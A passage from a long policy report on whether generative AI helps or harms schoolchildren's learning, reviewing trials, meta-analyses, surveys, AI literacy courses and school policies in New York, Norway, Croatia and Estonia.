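| AI tutor inside a maths practice program, US | 6,997 pupils, grades 6–8 | Randomised; same program without the tutor | Fewer questions completed; no overall gain on a later test |
| Gemini's Guided Learning in maths lessons, Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils, grades 7–8 | Randomised; ordinary lessons | Gain of 0.258 standard deviations |
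| Coursemojo, a reading and writing program, Tennessee | 2,045 pupils, grade 6 | Not randomised; ordinary lessons | About 8 points higher on the state test |
| Coursemojo, Texas | 2,771 pupils, grade 6 | Not randomised; ordinary lessons | 10.5 points higher on the state test; no difference on another test |
| GPT-4o chatbot, with or without study prompts, Germany | 241 pupils, grades 7–9 | Randomised; every group had a chatbot | Prompts made no difference to knowledge |
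| Any chatbot pupils chose to use, US | Users of a maths platform, grade 5 to university | Problems that are easy or hard to paste into a chatbot | Worse supervised results on the easy-to-paste kind |

The American trial in the top row is the most relevant to New York. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested pupils in the middle-school grades that the moratorium covers, assigned them at random, and measured what they had learned some time after they practised. Pupils with an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and learned no more overall than those without it. When the program also required three correct answers in a row before pupils could move on, those with the tutor did better on one item they had practised, but not on the broader test. The tutor didn't noticeably harm these pupils, but it took up some of their practice time and helped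 them little.

The gain in Sierra Leone was larger than in Nigeria, and the programme was longer, running for eight weeks during ordinary school hours. But the teachers also changed how they taught, which may explain some of the improvement. Pupils worked in pairs towards objectives the teacher had set, used prepared prompts and discussed the results as a class. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google was again one of the organisations behind the study.

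Coursemojo is the only product in the table that researchers tested solely on 11- and 12-year-olds. The results are promising, particularly because they come from state tests rather than the program's own exercises. But the schools were not randomly assigned, and a school that adopts a new reading program may well have a more energetic principal or be making other changes.

None of the six studies included pupils below fifth grade. Walker and colleagues may have missed some studies because they search mainly arXiv, an archive that computer scientists use more than primary-school researchers do. The repository they work from, AI Hub for Education's *Elementary (PK5)*, lists 405 papers under elementary education, but two of the latest are about Daoism as a method for AI in education and classifying educational content. The newest is a large randomised trial in rural China, dated December 2026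 and so too late for the review. Its title does not specify whether the AI was generative. Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, told Getting Down to Facts, a research project on Californian schools, that there is very little research on AI in early childhood.

The experimental evidence therefore mostly doesn't cover seven-year-olds who are learning to read. Results from older pupils may not apply to them, because a fifteen-year-old who uses AI to write an essay can already write, while a seven-year-old would be using it in place of a skill she hasn't learned. This is a reason for caution with young children. An advocate of AI could also point out that a program that listens to a child read aloud has little in common with a chatbot that does algebra.

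### Why averages settle so little

When studies are combined, the average effect on learning is usually positive. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 experiments other than their own and got an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found a moderate positive effect across 22 publications.

There are good reasons not to rely on these averages. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses, reports severe publication bias: studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect to 0.196, about a third of its original size. The effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9, a range that runs from very large harm to very large benefit. The pool covers older kinds of AI as well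 as chatbots, but results from before and after 2023 did not differ substantially.

*ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) criticised the underlying studies. Many define the use of ChatGPT loosely, compare it with something unsuitable, or measure outcomes with no clear link to lasting learning. For example, if pupils in the AI group can use the chatbot during the final test, a high score does not show how much they learned. In April 2026, Springer Nature retracted a much-cited 2025 meta-analysis in favour of ChatGPT because of discrepancies in its analysis, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

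The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concludes from the research that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that outsourcing tasks to it improves performance with no real gain in learning. Walker and colleagues agree about outsourcing but are less confident that guided use helps. They found that using AI to explain material or guide practice looks more promising than using it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning.

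### Surveys and correlations

Much of what people quote about AI and children doesn't come from experiments. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported by Axios, 55% of American teachers said that pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said that it makes critical thinking harder to build. Teachers' opinions are useful because they see a lot of pupils' work, but they cannot see how the same pupils would have done without AI.

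Pupils' opinions about what helps them learn are also unreliable. In an experiment in England that Walker and colleagues summarise, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more.

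*Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork* (Klarin et al., 2024) surveyed two groups of Swedish teenagers about chatbots and about their executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan, concentrate and resist distraction. Those who had more difficulty with these things rated chatbots as more useful for schoolwork. A single survey can't establish why. AI may weaken concentration, but it is at least as likely that teenagers who struggle to start an essay appreciate a tool that starts it for them, or that something else, such as poor sleep, affects both. The data are also from the first year or so of ChatGPT, before most of the younger teenagers had started using it.

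The same problem affects favourable findings. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor, during the 2025–26 school year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reported that those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay noted that the more frequent users may have been more motivated. The comparison could also understate Goblins' effect, because the district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling pupils. Only a randomised trial would settle the question, and the organisation that commissioned the study hopes to fund one.

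Rismanchian and colleagues (2026, last row of the table above) had no record of which pupils used AI, so they used existing data to compare two types of maths problem on the same platform. Pupils can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that requires them to work on a graph. After ChatGPT appeared, older students began to spend less time on the word problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who had previously got 80 of 100 right (odds of four to one) would then get about 75 (three to one).

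A general decline in motivation or the after-effects of school closures can't easily explain why one kind of problem fell further behind, because the same platform served both kinds. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, quoted Rismanchian's worry that this "cognitive surrender" might also be happening in writing and science. The data can't show that, and they contain little evidence of cognitive surrender among ten-year-olds.

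### Was Mamdani right about the studies?

Mamdani said that, apart from company-sponsored research, he had seen no study showing that AI benefits pupils below high school. The Stanford review contains nothing that contradicts him on elementary pupils. For middle school, three of the six papers reported a gain, and all three were available before September. Google sponsored the one from Sierra Leone, so it falls under his exception. Walker and colleagues do not say who funded the other two, which studied Coursemojo. If the company did, Mamdani's statement was correct, but if it did not, he had missed the best evidence against him. Either way, the largest randomised trial in those grades, of nearly 7,000 American pupils, supports him.

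His statement is accurate, but it is a weak argument because hardly anybody had run a good trial of generative AI with young pupils before 2026. He would not have seen a study showing a benefit even if the benefit were real. An opponent could have said just as accurately that no experiment had shown chatbots to harm eight-year-olds. New York's own March guidance was more neutral, calling the long-term effects on children "not fully understood", as the Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All* noted.

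Norway's Malthe-Sørenssen committee went further than Mamdani with its claim about the long-term harm of offloading mental work to AI. The Turkish exam and the English reading experiment support a short-term version of that claim for teenagers, but nobody has followed pupils for years. Among the trials in the Stanford review, the longest gap between using a chatbot and taking an unaided test seems to be 45 days, in a study of 85 Brazilian undergraduates. Those who had prepared with ChatGPT did worse on that test than those who had used other resources. This result is a reason to take the committee's claim seriously, but not enough to establish it.

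### An age limit or a rule about tools

No experiment supports one age limit over another, whether 11, 13, 14 or 16. To justify a particular limit, researchers would have to give the same tool to pupils above and below it and show that the tool helps the older ones and harms the younger ones, which nobody seems to have done. The clearest evidence of harm comes from pupils of about 14 to 17, so the experiments, read literally, would justify restricting teenagers before younger children. Norway wants to introduce this age group to AI gradually, and New York is enrolling some of them in pilots.

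Researchers have studied teenagers mainly because they are easier to study. Norway's argument about young children's knowledge and self-regulation is plausible and fits the mechanism that Bastani and colleagues describe, but it is still an inference. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a new Harvard resource, based on 5,000 studies, which emphasises that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. If the skill matters as much as the age, a single age limit for all subjects is too crude. A twelve-year-old who reads fluently but is only starting algebra might safely use AI to discuss a novel, though not to solve equations.

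The evidence better supports a rule about how AI tools are designed, at least as a way to prevent harm. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of the same model on pupils of the same age at the same school, and the version that withheld answers, GPT Tutor, did not lower exam scores. But a rule allowing AI tutors and banning plain chatbots would be too simple. In an American experiment that Walker and colleagues summarise, college students learned more when the AI immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. GPT Tutor's hints drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, which may be why they did no harm. Software that only refuses to answer could fail to help a confused child.

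Even a purpose-built tutor can harm learning. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at a large American university would add an AI tutor to their courses. The experiment covered 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also took part much less in the rest of the online course. They may have used the tutor in place of readings and exercises that worked better, which restricting the tutor's answers would not prevent. The effect could well be smaller in school, because sixth-graders in a supervised lesson don't manage their own time as undergraduates do.

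In both successful school trials, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, a teacher set the task and stayed in charge of the lesson. That arrangement is closer to Norway's plan for grades 8 to 10 than to a complete ban or unrestricted use. But neither trial compared competent teachers with unprepared ones, so Norway's condition that teachers be competent is sensible but untested.

The lesson for New York's high-school pilots is mostly about how to measure learning. The trial with nearly 7,000 younger pupils suggests that maths coaching of the kind Edia offers can slow practice down without improving later results. If the city looks only at how well pupils do while using the program, it could mistake good practice scores for learning, which is also a risk with GPT Tutor's scores. A short test without AI a few weeks later, also given to similar classes outside the pilots, would be much more informative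 and would not cost much.

The concern raised by the experiments applies only to the parts of Croatia's course that invite pupils to solve ordinary school tasks with AI. The Turkish pupils lost practice in maths because a chatbot did the maths for them. A Croatian sixth-grader who changes a few words in a prompt during a voluntary weekly lesson is not skipping anything she would otherwise have practised.

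All three authorities let teachers prepare lessons with AI, and there is some evidence that this harms pupils who never used it themselves. Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, and colleagues gave a random selection of 193 Turkish teachers a chatbot for planning, assessment and other work for one semester. Their 2,816 pupils were in grades 5 to 12. Walker and colleagues report that pupils whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers might have been using AI to generate material with very little interaction. By contrast, science teachers in an English trial saved about 25 minutes a week on preparation with ChatGPT, and their lesson plans were no worse. New York's exemption for teachers is probably still reasonable, but teachers' use of AI is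 not obviously safer for a fifth-grader than a supervised reading program that the moratorium forbids.

Better evidence is coming, but little of it concerns young children. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announced evaluations covering about 21,000 American pupils in fourteen states, including users of Goblins and apparently of Quill, one of New York's five pilot programs. The non-profit has promised to publish every result. The studies compare users with similar non-users instead of assigning pupils at random, so they will share some of the Arizona study's weaknesses. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* invited secondary schools to join three randomised trials in spring and summer 2027. One will compare guided and standard chatbots with revision without AI, and test pupils without help one to two weeks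 later. The pupils will be in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15. The results will come too late for the advice that Norway's Directorate is due to give the ministry in March and the report due in New York in April.

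## Can children learn about AI without using it, and when should they start?

Kari Nessa Nordtun, Norway's education minister, thinks young pupils should learn about AI but not use it until lower secondary school. In Croatia, CARNET wants pupils to develop understanding, critical judgment and responsible use together from fifth grade, so they enter prompts as well as study how the tools work. Richard Buery, who criticised New York's moratorium, fears that children who don't learn to use AI properly at school will misuse it at home. If he is right, school is a safer place to practise than home, because a teacher is there when the chatbot gets something wrong.

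They disagree partly because they have different kinds of learning in mind. A child can learn why a program makes mistakes from paper cards. Stopping to question a chatbot's answer while doing homework is more of a habit, and people rarely pick up a habit just by hearing it explained. Nordtun's position is therefore easier to defend for knowledge about AI than for behaviour.

### Training a classifier with paper monsters

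Computing teachers call lessons without computers "unplugged". *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) describes a mostly unplugged course for Italian fifth-graders, who are about ten. In one lesson, pupils work out what members of a fictional monster family have in common, then decide whether new monsters belong. They are doing by hand the job of a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into groups.

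In an invented version, the teacher hands out six cards, three labelled "family" and three "stranger". All three family members have horns. The first also has stripes and a tail, the second has stripes but no tail, and the third has a tail but no stripes. None of the strangers has horns, but one has stripes and another has a tail.

Most children will probably notice the horns and propose that any monster with horns belongs to the family. Another group might say that a monster belongs if it has at least two of the three features. Both rules sort all six cards correctly. The teacher then brings out six new cards and reveals the correct answers only after the pupils have applied each rule. The wrong answers are in bold.

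| New monster | Features | Correct answer | Horns rule | Two-of-three rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horns, stripes, tail | Family | Family | Family |
| 2 | Horns, stripes | Family | Family | Family |
| 3 | Stripes, tail | Family | **Stranger** | Family |
| 4 | Horns | Stranger | **Family** | Stranger |
| 5 | Stripes, tail | Stranger | Stranger | **Family** |
| 6 | None | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger |

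Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. The horns rule scores 4/6, or 67%, and the two-of-three rule 5/6, or 83%. Both were perfect on the first six cards, so pupils see that a rule can fit the known examples better than it fits new ones, which computer scientists call overfitting. They may also notice that monsters 3 and 5 have identical features. No rule based only on horns, stripes and tails can get both right, so the class would have to collect other information to tell them apart.

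The horns rule also shows how biased data can cause errors. The family has hornless members, but none of them was on the first six cards, so the rule wrongly excludes them. It makes the opposite mistake with monster 4, which it wrongly includes. Carrisi and colleagues discuss both kinds of error using poisonous and harmless fish, where a ten-year-old can easily see that one mistake is worse than the other.

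Sorting monsters explains less about chatbots, which write text. A paper exercise about chatbots could use ten slips, each with a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is". Six end with "Sydney" and four with "Canberra", the correct answer. A pupil playing the chatbot must choose the most common ending, and so writes that the capital is Sydney. The game shows why a fluent sentence can be false, although real chatbots learn from vastly more text, take more context into account and get this question right.

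Teachers can also use a chatbot in front of the class, or bring a printout of its answers. In one example from the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), pupils plan a day for a tourist in their home town. The teacher supplies restaurant recommendations from an AI tool, and the pupils check other sources to see whether any are out of date or invented. The topic is well chosen because children know their own town and can catch mistakes they would miss in a text about an unfamiliar subject.

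### Knowledge, confidence and behaviour

The Italian course had 31 pupils in two classes and ran for four two-hour sessions, the last of which was for tests and feedback. On one exercise, fewer than one in ten pupils could give a valid reason for their answer at the start, but 13 of the 23 who took the final test could. Many pupils initially thought that AI systems have emotions or are morally superior to people. By the end, 17 of the 23 could identify errors that AI makes.

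These results are encouraging for children of that age, especially since about a third of the class had special educational needs. But the study had no comparison group, and the large improvement was on an exercise the pupils had already done at the start. The teacher was also a university mathematics professor with long experience of computing in schools, so a Croatian art teacher with one training session might not do as well.

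Other researchers ask pupils how much they think they know instead of testing them. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) uses surveys of pupils in Years 7 to 10 at three state schools in New South Wales, with 205 responding before a one-off AI workshop and 163 afterwards. The surveys covered knowledge of AI, confidence in using it, and topics such as privacy and deepfakes. Such a workshop could easily raise pupils' confidence without changing how they respond to a doubtful answer from a chatbot.

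The best evidence on behaviour is from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. The pupils also worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would produce a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot.

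Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils did not know that. The researchers recorded whether pupils used the incomplete prompts and whether they asked a follow-up question when the answer was poor.

| Measure | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
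| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The rate of follow-up questions more than doubled, a large change for two hours of teaching. Pupils in the workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The scores improved only a little, and they measured work done with the chatbot, so they don't show that pupils learned more science.

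Pupils' ratings of AI and of their own understanding barely changed after the workshop, and did not predict their behaviour or their scores. This is a good reason to be sceptical of AI literacy programmes that report only survey results.

The French study has weaknesses too. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The researchers also did not measure whether pupils checked facts against an outside source, which is what most people mean when they say children should learn to be critical of AI. Pupils who only ask the same chatbot a follow-up question can get a second wrong answer.

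In a school study by Puppart and Aru (2025), cited by Clerc and colleagues, a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. It is one of several school studies that Clerc and colleagues describe as often small, exploratory or without a comparison group, so it doesn't prove that such lessons fail. But it suggests that a pupil who can explain why chatbots make things up may still not notice when one does.

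### Whether using the tools adds anything

None of the studies above taught the same lesson about AI to two groups and let only one of them use the tool. The French pupils received explanation and practice together, and the comparison group received neither, so the improvement could have come from the explanation alone.

An earlier Italian study of fifth- and sixth-graders by Baldoni and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. According to Carrisi and colleagues, it found that activities with AI tools and robots did not improve pupils' computing skills or their awareness of how AI works more than other activities did. That supports Nordtun, at least against the idea that children will learn how AI works by being around it.

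On the other side, *ActiveAI* (2024) describes four online modules for schools, with tests before and after. Pupils improved significantly on four of the seven learning objectives, all of which involved interactive tasks. Gains were smaller for objectives that involved passive reading. But an interactive task need not involve a chatbot, and sorting monsters is also interactive. Seven objectives are also a small basis for a general rule.

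*Teaching AI Interactively* (2026), a report on a university course, cites research finding that unplugged activities work best when guided programming practice follows them. Undergraduates learning to program differ greatly from ten-year-olds, but starting on paper and then moving to the computer would suit a school quite well.

Carrisi and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They considered it essential for pupils to try a machine-learning tool, so their first module included AI for Oceans, a game in which children train a program to recognise fish. If a child labels an apple as a fish, the program starts making the same mistake. So even a course that its designers call unplugged included some hands-on use of AI, though with a simple classifier rather than a chatbot. Norway and New York would allow both this game and Croatia's exercise with fruit and vegetables. The choice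 between using AI and not using it is therefore less stark than Nordtun's and CARNET's positions suggest.

Buery's argument is about a different skill. The French pupils who had not attended the workshop did worse when they replaced a good suggested prompt with their own, while those who had attended did not. So access to a chatbot did not by itself teach teenagers to use one, and guidance probably helped. This supports his argument, but only for 13- to 15-year-olds. It doesn't show that pupils kept up the habit at home, since they did the tasks at school, two days after the workshop, with a researcher's questionnaire prompting them to judge each answer.

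### What the Commission and the OECD expect of pupils

The European Commission and the OECD presented an AI literacy framework on 18 June 2026, the day before Støre's press conference. The framework sets out 19 competences in four areas. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists the lack of a shared definition of AI literacy among the reasons for creating it.

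- Engage with AI (seven competences): recognise AI in daily life, judge its output, and understand recommendations, bias and energy use.
- Create with AI (four): use AI to develop ideas while respecting other people's work.
- Manage AI (four): decide which parts of a task to give to AI, if any.
- Shape AI (four): examine how systems work, and design or improve them.

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. When judging AI output, for example, pupils at the basic level understand why and how to verify an answer. At the intermediate level they check it against trusted sources, and at the advanced level they justify accepting, revising or rejecting it. According to Rostan in *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, the levels do not correspond to grades or ages, so they do not set an official starting age.

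The framework supports Nordtun more than its title suggests. Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a note on the framework's launch, that it includes offline activities for pupils without access to AI tools, and that deciding not to use AI can be a responsible choice. The OECD and European Union provide 57 classroom examples, one for each level of each competence. Only about six clearly require pupils to use generative AI themselves, four of them at the advanced level, and a few others are ambiguous. A teacher could run all 21 examples in the first area, the framework's foundation for the rest, without any pupil typing a prompt.

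In one activity, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when a picture doesn't fit the rules. The OECD and European Union place this activity under managing AI, but it would work as well as a first lesson. In another, pupils vote on a class pet and compare the result with surveys of their grade and of the whole school. If most of the class wants a hamster and most of the school wants a rabbit, an AI system trained only on the class's votes would recommend the wrong animal to the rest of the school.

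Part of the framework also supports CARNET's position. Even at the basic level, one of the competences for creating with AI involves generating an image, story or model, which requires an AI tool. A Norwegian school that followed the recommendations could therefore teach most of the framework by seventh grade but would have to leave some of it until eighth.

In November 2026 the Council of Europe's committee on AI and education unanimously elected Bilić, who leads the Croatian project, as its vice-chair, according to Bug.hr's *Hrvatska dobila potpredsjednika Odbora za umjetnu inteligenciju i obrazovanje Vijeća Europe*. The committee also recognised AI and data literacy as a precondition for using AI responsibly. Taken literally, that means teaching literacy before use, which is closer to Norway's approach than to a course in which fifth-graders enter prompts.

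### What PISA will measure in 2029

The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy as part of PISA from 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the assessment framework, which the OECD will revise before the test. Media and Learning reported the draft's release in February in *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*.

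The draft covers five competences. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating media, a quarter on creating media, and the remaining half on acting ethically, using digital tools, and participating and collaborating online. In some short tasks, pupils say whether an image is AI-generated or in which situations they would use a chatbot.

In the sample longer task, a pupil plays a newspaper employee whose manager sends her a piece of news. She uses a simulated browser, with search results of varying quality, to decide whether the news is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and sends back her verdict with the sources that support it. She may then have to write a social media post with a simulated AI tool. The software can record what she searched for and opened, as well as her answer.

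This should measure whether pupils check a claim against outside sources, a behaviour missing from the French study. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues warn that pupils who pick an option in an abstract question may not do the same in real life. A drawback of the simulation for this comparison is that unfamiliar tools make a task harder, so a pupil with little experience of chatbots might lose points for clumsiness rather than poor judgment.

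The 2029 PISA results also won't show whether Norway or Croatia was right about younger children. Most of the pupils tested will have been born in 2013. In Norway they had already reached eighth grade when the new recommendations took effect, so the advice against access in grades 1 to 7 never applied to them. In Croatia most of the same age group are in seventh grade and could have taken the AI course since fifth if their school had joined at once, but few did. PISA also normally reports on the United States as a whole, not on New York City.

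### Estonia puts chatbots in upper secondary schools

Estonia has committed the most to hands-on use among the countries discussed here. Its AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) aimed to reach all 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 (about 16 to 18 years old) and 4,700 teachers in 2025/26 (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, 2025). Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that participation is voluntary but that 99% of upper secondary schools took part in the first year (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

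Estonia started with teachers, who had free access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. Schools set up groups in which teachers compared what worked in their subjects. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 59% of teachers had activated their accounts by December and 71% by March 2026. Norway also wants teachers to be competent before pupils get access, but Estonia organised the preparation before pupils were waiting for access.

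Rules on minors' data delayed pupils' access, Eesti Elu reported, and the programme worked with parliament on changing the law. Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026), citing the education minister, reports that about half of the 20,000 pupils were using the new platform, which Estonia developed with OpenAI, by May 2026. In November, Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education.

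These figures all measure uptake. An activated account doesn't show that a teacher uses it well, and results on what pupils have learned do not yet seem to be public. Because of the delay, half of the pupils started months before the others, so researchers may have been able to compare the two groups on a test like the French one, although the comparison would be skewed if the keenest schools started first.

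Estonia and Norway agree about young children, although Estonia is sometimes presented as Norway's opposite. Kalda said the Estonian programme was not approaching primary pupils yet and was waiting for an impact study, because they were unlikely to have the necessary critical thinking skills. Nordtun gave almost the same reason in June. If anything, Estonia is more cautious about age, since it began with pupils about three years older than the eighth-graders who are allowed gradual access in Norway.

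### A starting age for lessons and another for chatbots

No experiment has compared how much children of different ages benefit from the same AI lessons, so the research doesn't show that eleven is a better starting age than nine or thirteen. It does suggest that lessons about AI and practice with chatbots don't have to start at the same time.

The Italian pupils were about ten and coped with classification, accuracy and misleading rules, mostly on paper. One small study is weak evidence for a national curriculum, but the lessons cost little, overlap with ordinary mathematics and don't expose pupils to chatbots. There is no good reason to delay them until eighth or ninth grade, so Croatia's choice of fifth grade looks sensible for this part of its course.

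The only encouraging behavioural results here for chatbot practice come from pupils aged 13 to 15. They support Norway's plan to begin in eighth grade, but fit less well with New York's policy, under which most pupils of that age have no such lessons. The French workshop lasted two hours, so a New York high school could fit most of it into the 90 minutes a year that the city gives its pupils. It is not known whether pupils would still ask follow-up questions the next spring.

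Croatian fifth-graders who enter ready-made prompts with a teacher beside them probably face little risk. But CARNET has no evidence that they understand AI better than they would after a demonstration and a card game. It could easily find out by having some schools teach the course with prompts and others with the demonstration and game. The case for earlier practice depends mostly on how many eleven-year-olds already use chatbots alone, because the habit of checking answers is more useful to a child who already uses a chatbot than to one who won't for another two years.

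## Do school rules change how pupils use AI?

Many children were using chatbots before Norway and New York decided to restrict them at school. A school can remove a tool from its own devices, but pupils may keep using it at home, so a rule could work well in lessons but change little about how they do homework. Nobody seems to have measured either effect yet. The available evidence comes from surveys from before the new policies, early accounts of New York's moratorium, and Norway's experience with smartphones.

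### What Norwegian heads reported

For *Spørsmål til Skole-Norge* ("Questions for Norway's schools"), Ryssevik, Haukanes and colleagues (2026) asked heads in autumn 2025 whether their school used AI tools in its teaching, and 65% of primary and 89% of lower secondary heads said it did. In June, Digi.no published an NTB story that reported these figures as the shares of heads who said that their pupils used AI. The answers don't show how many pupils used it or how often.

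A head can truthfully answer yes whether one class has tried Copilot once or every pupil uses it daily. The questionnaire also didn't define "AI". Ryssevik and colleagues think most heads had generative tools in mind, but some may have counted a maths program that only picks the next exercise.

Interviews with some of the same heads confirm that their survey answers were imprecise. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* ("Artificial intelligence in school"), a study for the Directorate (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), reports interviews with 27 of them, from 8 primary, 10 lower secondary and 9 upper secondary schools. About a third of these heads had answered in the survey that their school did not use AI, but the interviews showed that someone at every school was using it. One upper secondary head had answered yes only because the school had access to a chatbot, and thought that few people used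 it.

Marti and colleagues chose the schools for variety, so their counts don't represent the country. They classed twelve schools as working with AI systematically, including three of the eight primary schools. Six used it without much of a plan, and nine were waiting. They did not study pupils' use of AI on their own initiative, which is the hardest use for a school rule to influence.

Few schools already had the age limit that the government later recommended. Ryssevik and colleagues found that, of the schools for grades 1 to 10 that used AI, 19% had an age limit and another 21% were working on one. About half of the schools with a limit gave pupils access from fifth grade, and 16% gave it earlier. To follow the June recommendation, some schools would therefore need to tighten their limits, and many others would need to adopt one for the first time.

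### What children say they do

Surveys of children give a better idea of use, although the results depend heavily on the question. In a survey by Denmark's education ministry, 44% of sixth- and eighth-graders said they use AI for schoolwork, in lessons or at home, Jyllands-Posten reported. Of those who use it, 23%, or about one in ten of all pupils surveyed, said they do so to get an answer without solving the task themselves.

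The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Pew's figure for 2024 was 26%, but that survey asked only about ChatGPT, so the broader question accounts for part of the increase.

Two other surveys included younger children. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that studies children and technology, found that 86% of those aged 9 to 17 had used AI in some form. It surveyed 1,204 children in March, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). In Europe, the research project EU Kids Online put the figure at 89% among 9- to 16-year-olds, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative AI, the new Google?* The project also looked at AI in search engines, social media and messaging services.

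In the latest PISA round, from 2025, one in five 15-year-olds across OECD countries, on average, said they use AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European children, 9–16 | Used generative AI between March and October 2025 | 89% |
| American children, 9–17 | Have ever used AI in some form | 86% |
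| American teenagers, 13–17 | Have used a chatbot for schoolwork | 54% |
| Danish pupils, grades 6 and 8 | Use AI for schoolwork, in lessons or at home | 44% |
| 15-year-olds, OECD average | Use AI for schoolwork almost daily | About 20% |

Nearly all children have come across generative AI, but far fewer rely on it for schoolwork. None of the figures is specific to New York City or Croatia, and New York's officials declined to release their own survey. Most of the surveys also combine use at school with use at home, so they can't show how much of that use a school could prevent.

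### AI inside other software

A school that wants to keep pupils away from generative AI has to do more than block ChatGPT, because other software uses it too. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists Google's search engine, which now summarises results with generative AI by default, and the design features in Canva and PowerPoint. Some translation, read-aloud and predictive-text tools also use it.

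Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with Google's AI summaries. But a pupil who searches for the causes of the First World War will probably read the summary before remembering the rule. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that turning off generative AI for whole schools may be impossible. He thinks districts that announce a ban usually mean a ban on chatbots and on tools that write pupils' essays or solve their maths problems.

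Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigned for a longer pause, said the claim that schools shouldn't try to limit AI because it is everywhere is a "lazy argument". She is right that an incomplete rule can still be useful. If a school removes AI essay-writing tools but leaves AI search summaries, pupils still have to write their own essays in class. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and families at Georgetown University, also thinks districts can turn off the most problematic functions, though she would prefer individual schools or communities to set the policy.

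New York said it would drop 38 previously approved programs or disable their AI functions, Gould reported. Officials did not name the programs, which makes it hard for parents and teachers to check that the functions have been removed or disabled. Samuels acknowledged that schools may have other AI tools, particularly where a company has added AI in an update.

In Norway this work falls to the municipalities, and the AI tools pupils could open before June varied greatly. One primary school in Marti and colleagues' study blocked every AI tool on pupils' devices. At another, every pupil, regardless of grade, had a chatbot on a school laptop. The head of a third school did not know whether first-graders' devices had Copilot. Blocking a stand-alone chatbot is clearly feasible, but only if someone knows it is on the devices.

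### Homework and the problem of proof

Neither Norway's recommendations nor New York's moratorium controls a pupil's own phone at home. New York treats undisclosed AI use like plagiarism, with consequences ranging from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told Gould that pupils often use AI for papers and homework but that this is hard to prove. Some also said the education department had not made clear how to discipline those pupils.

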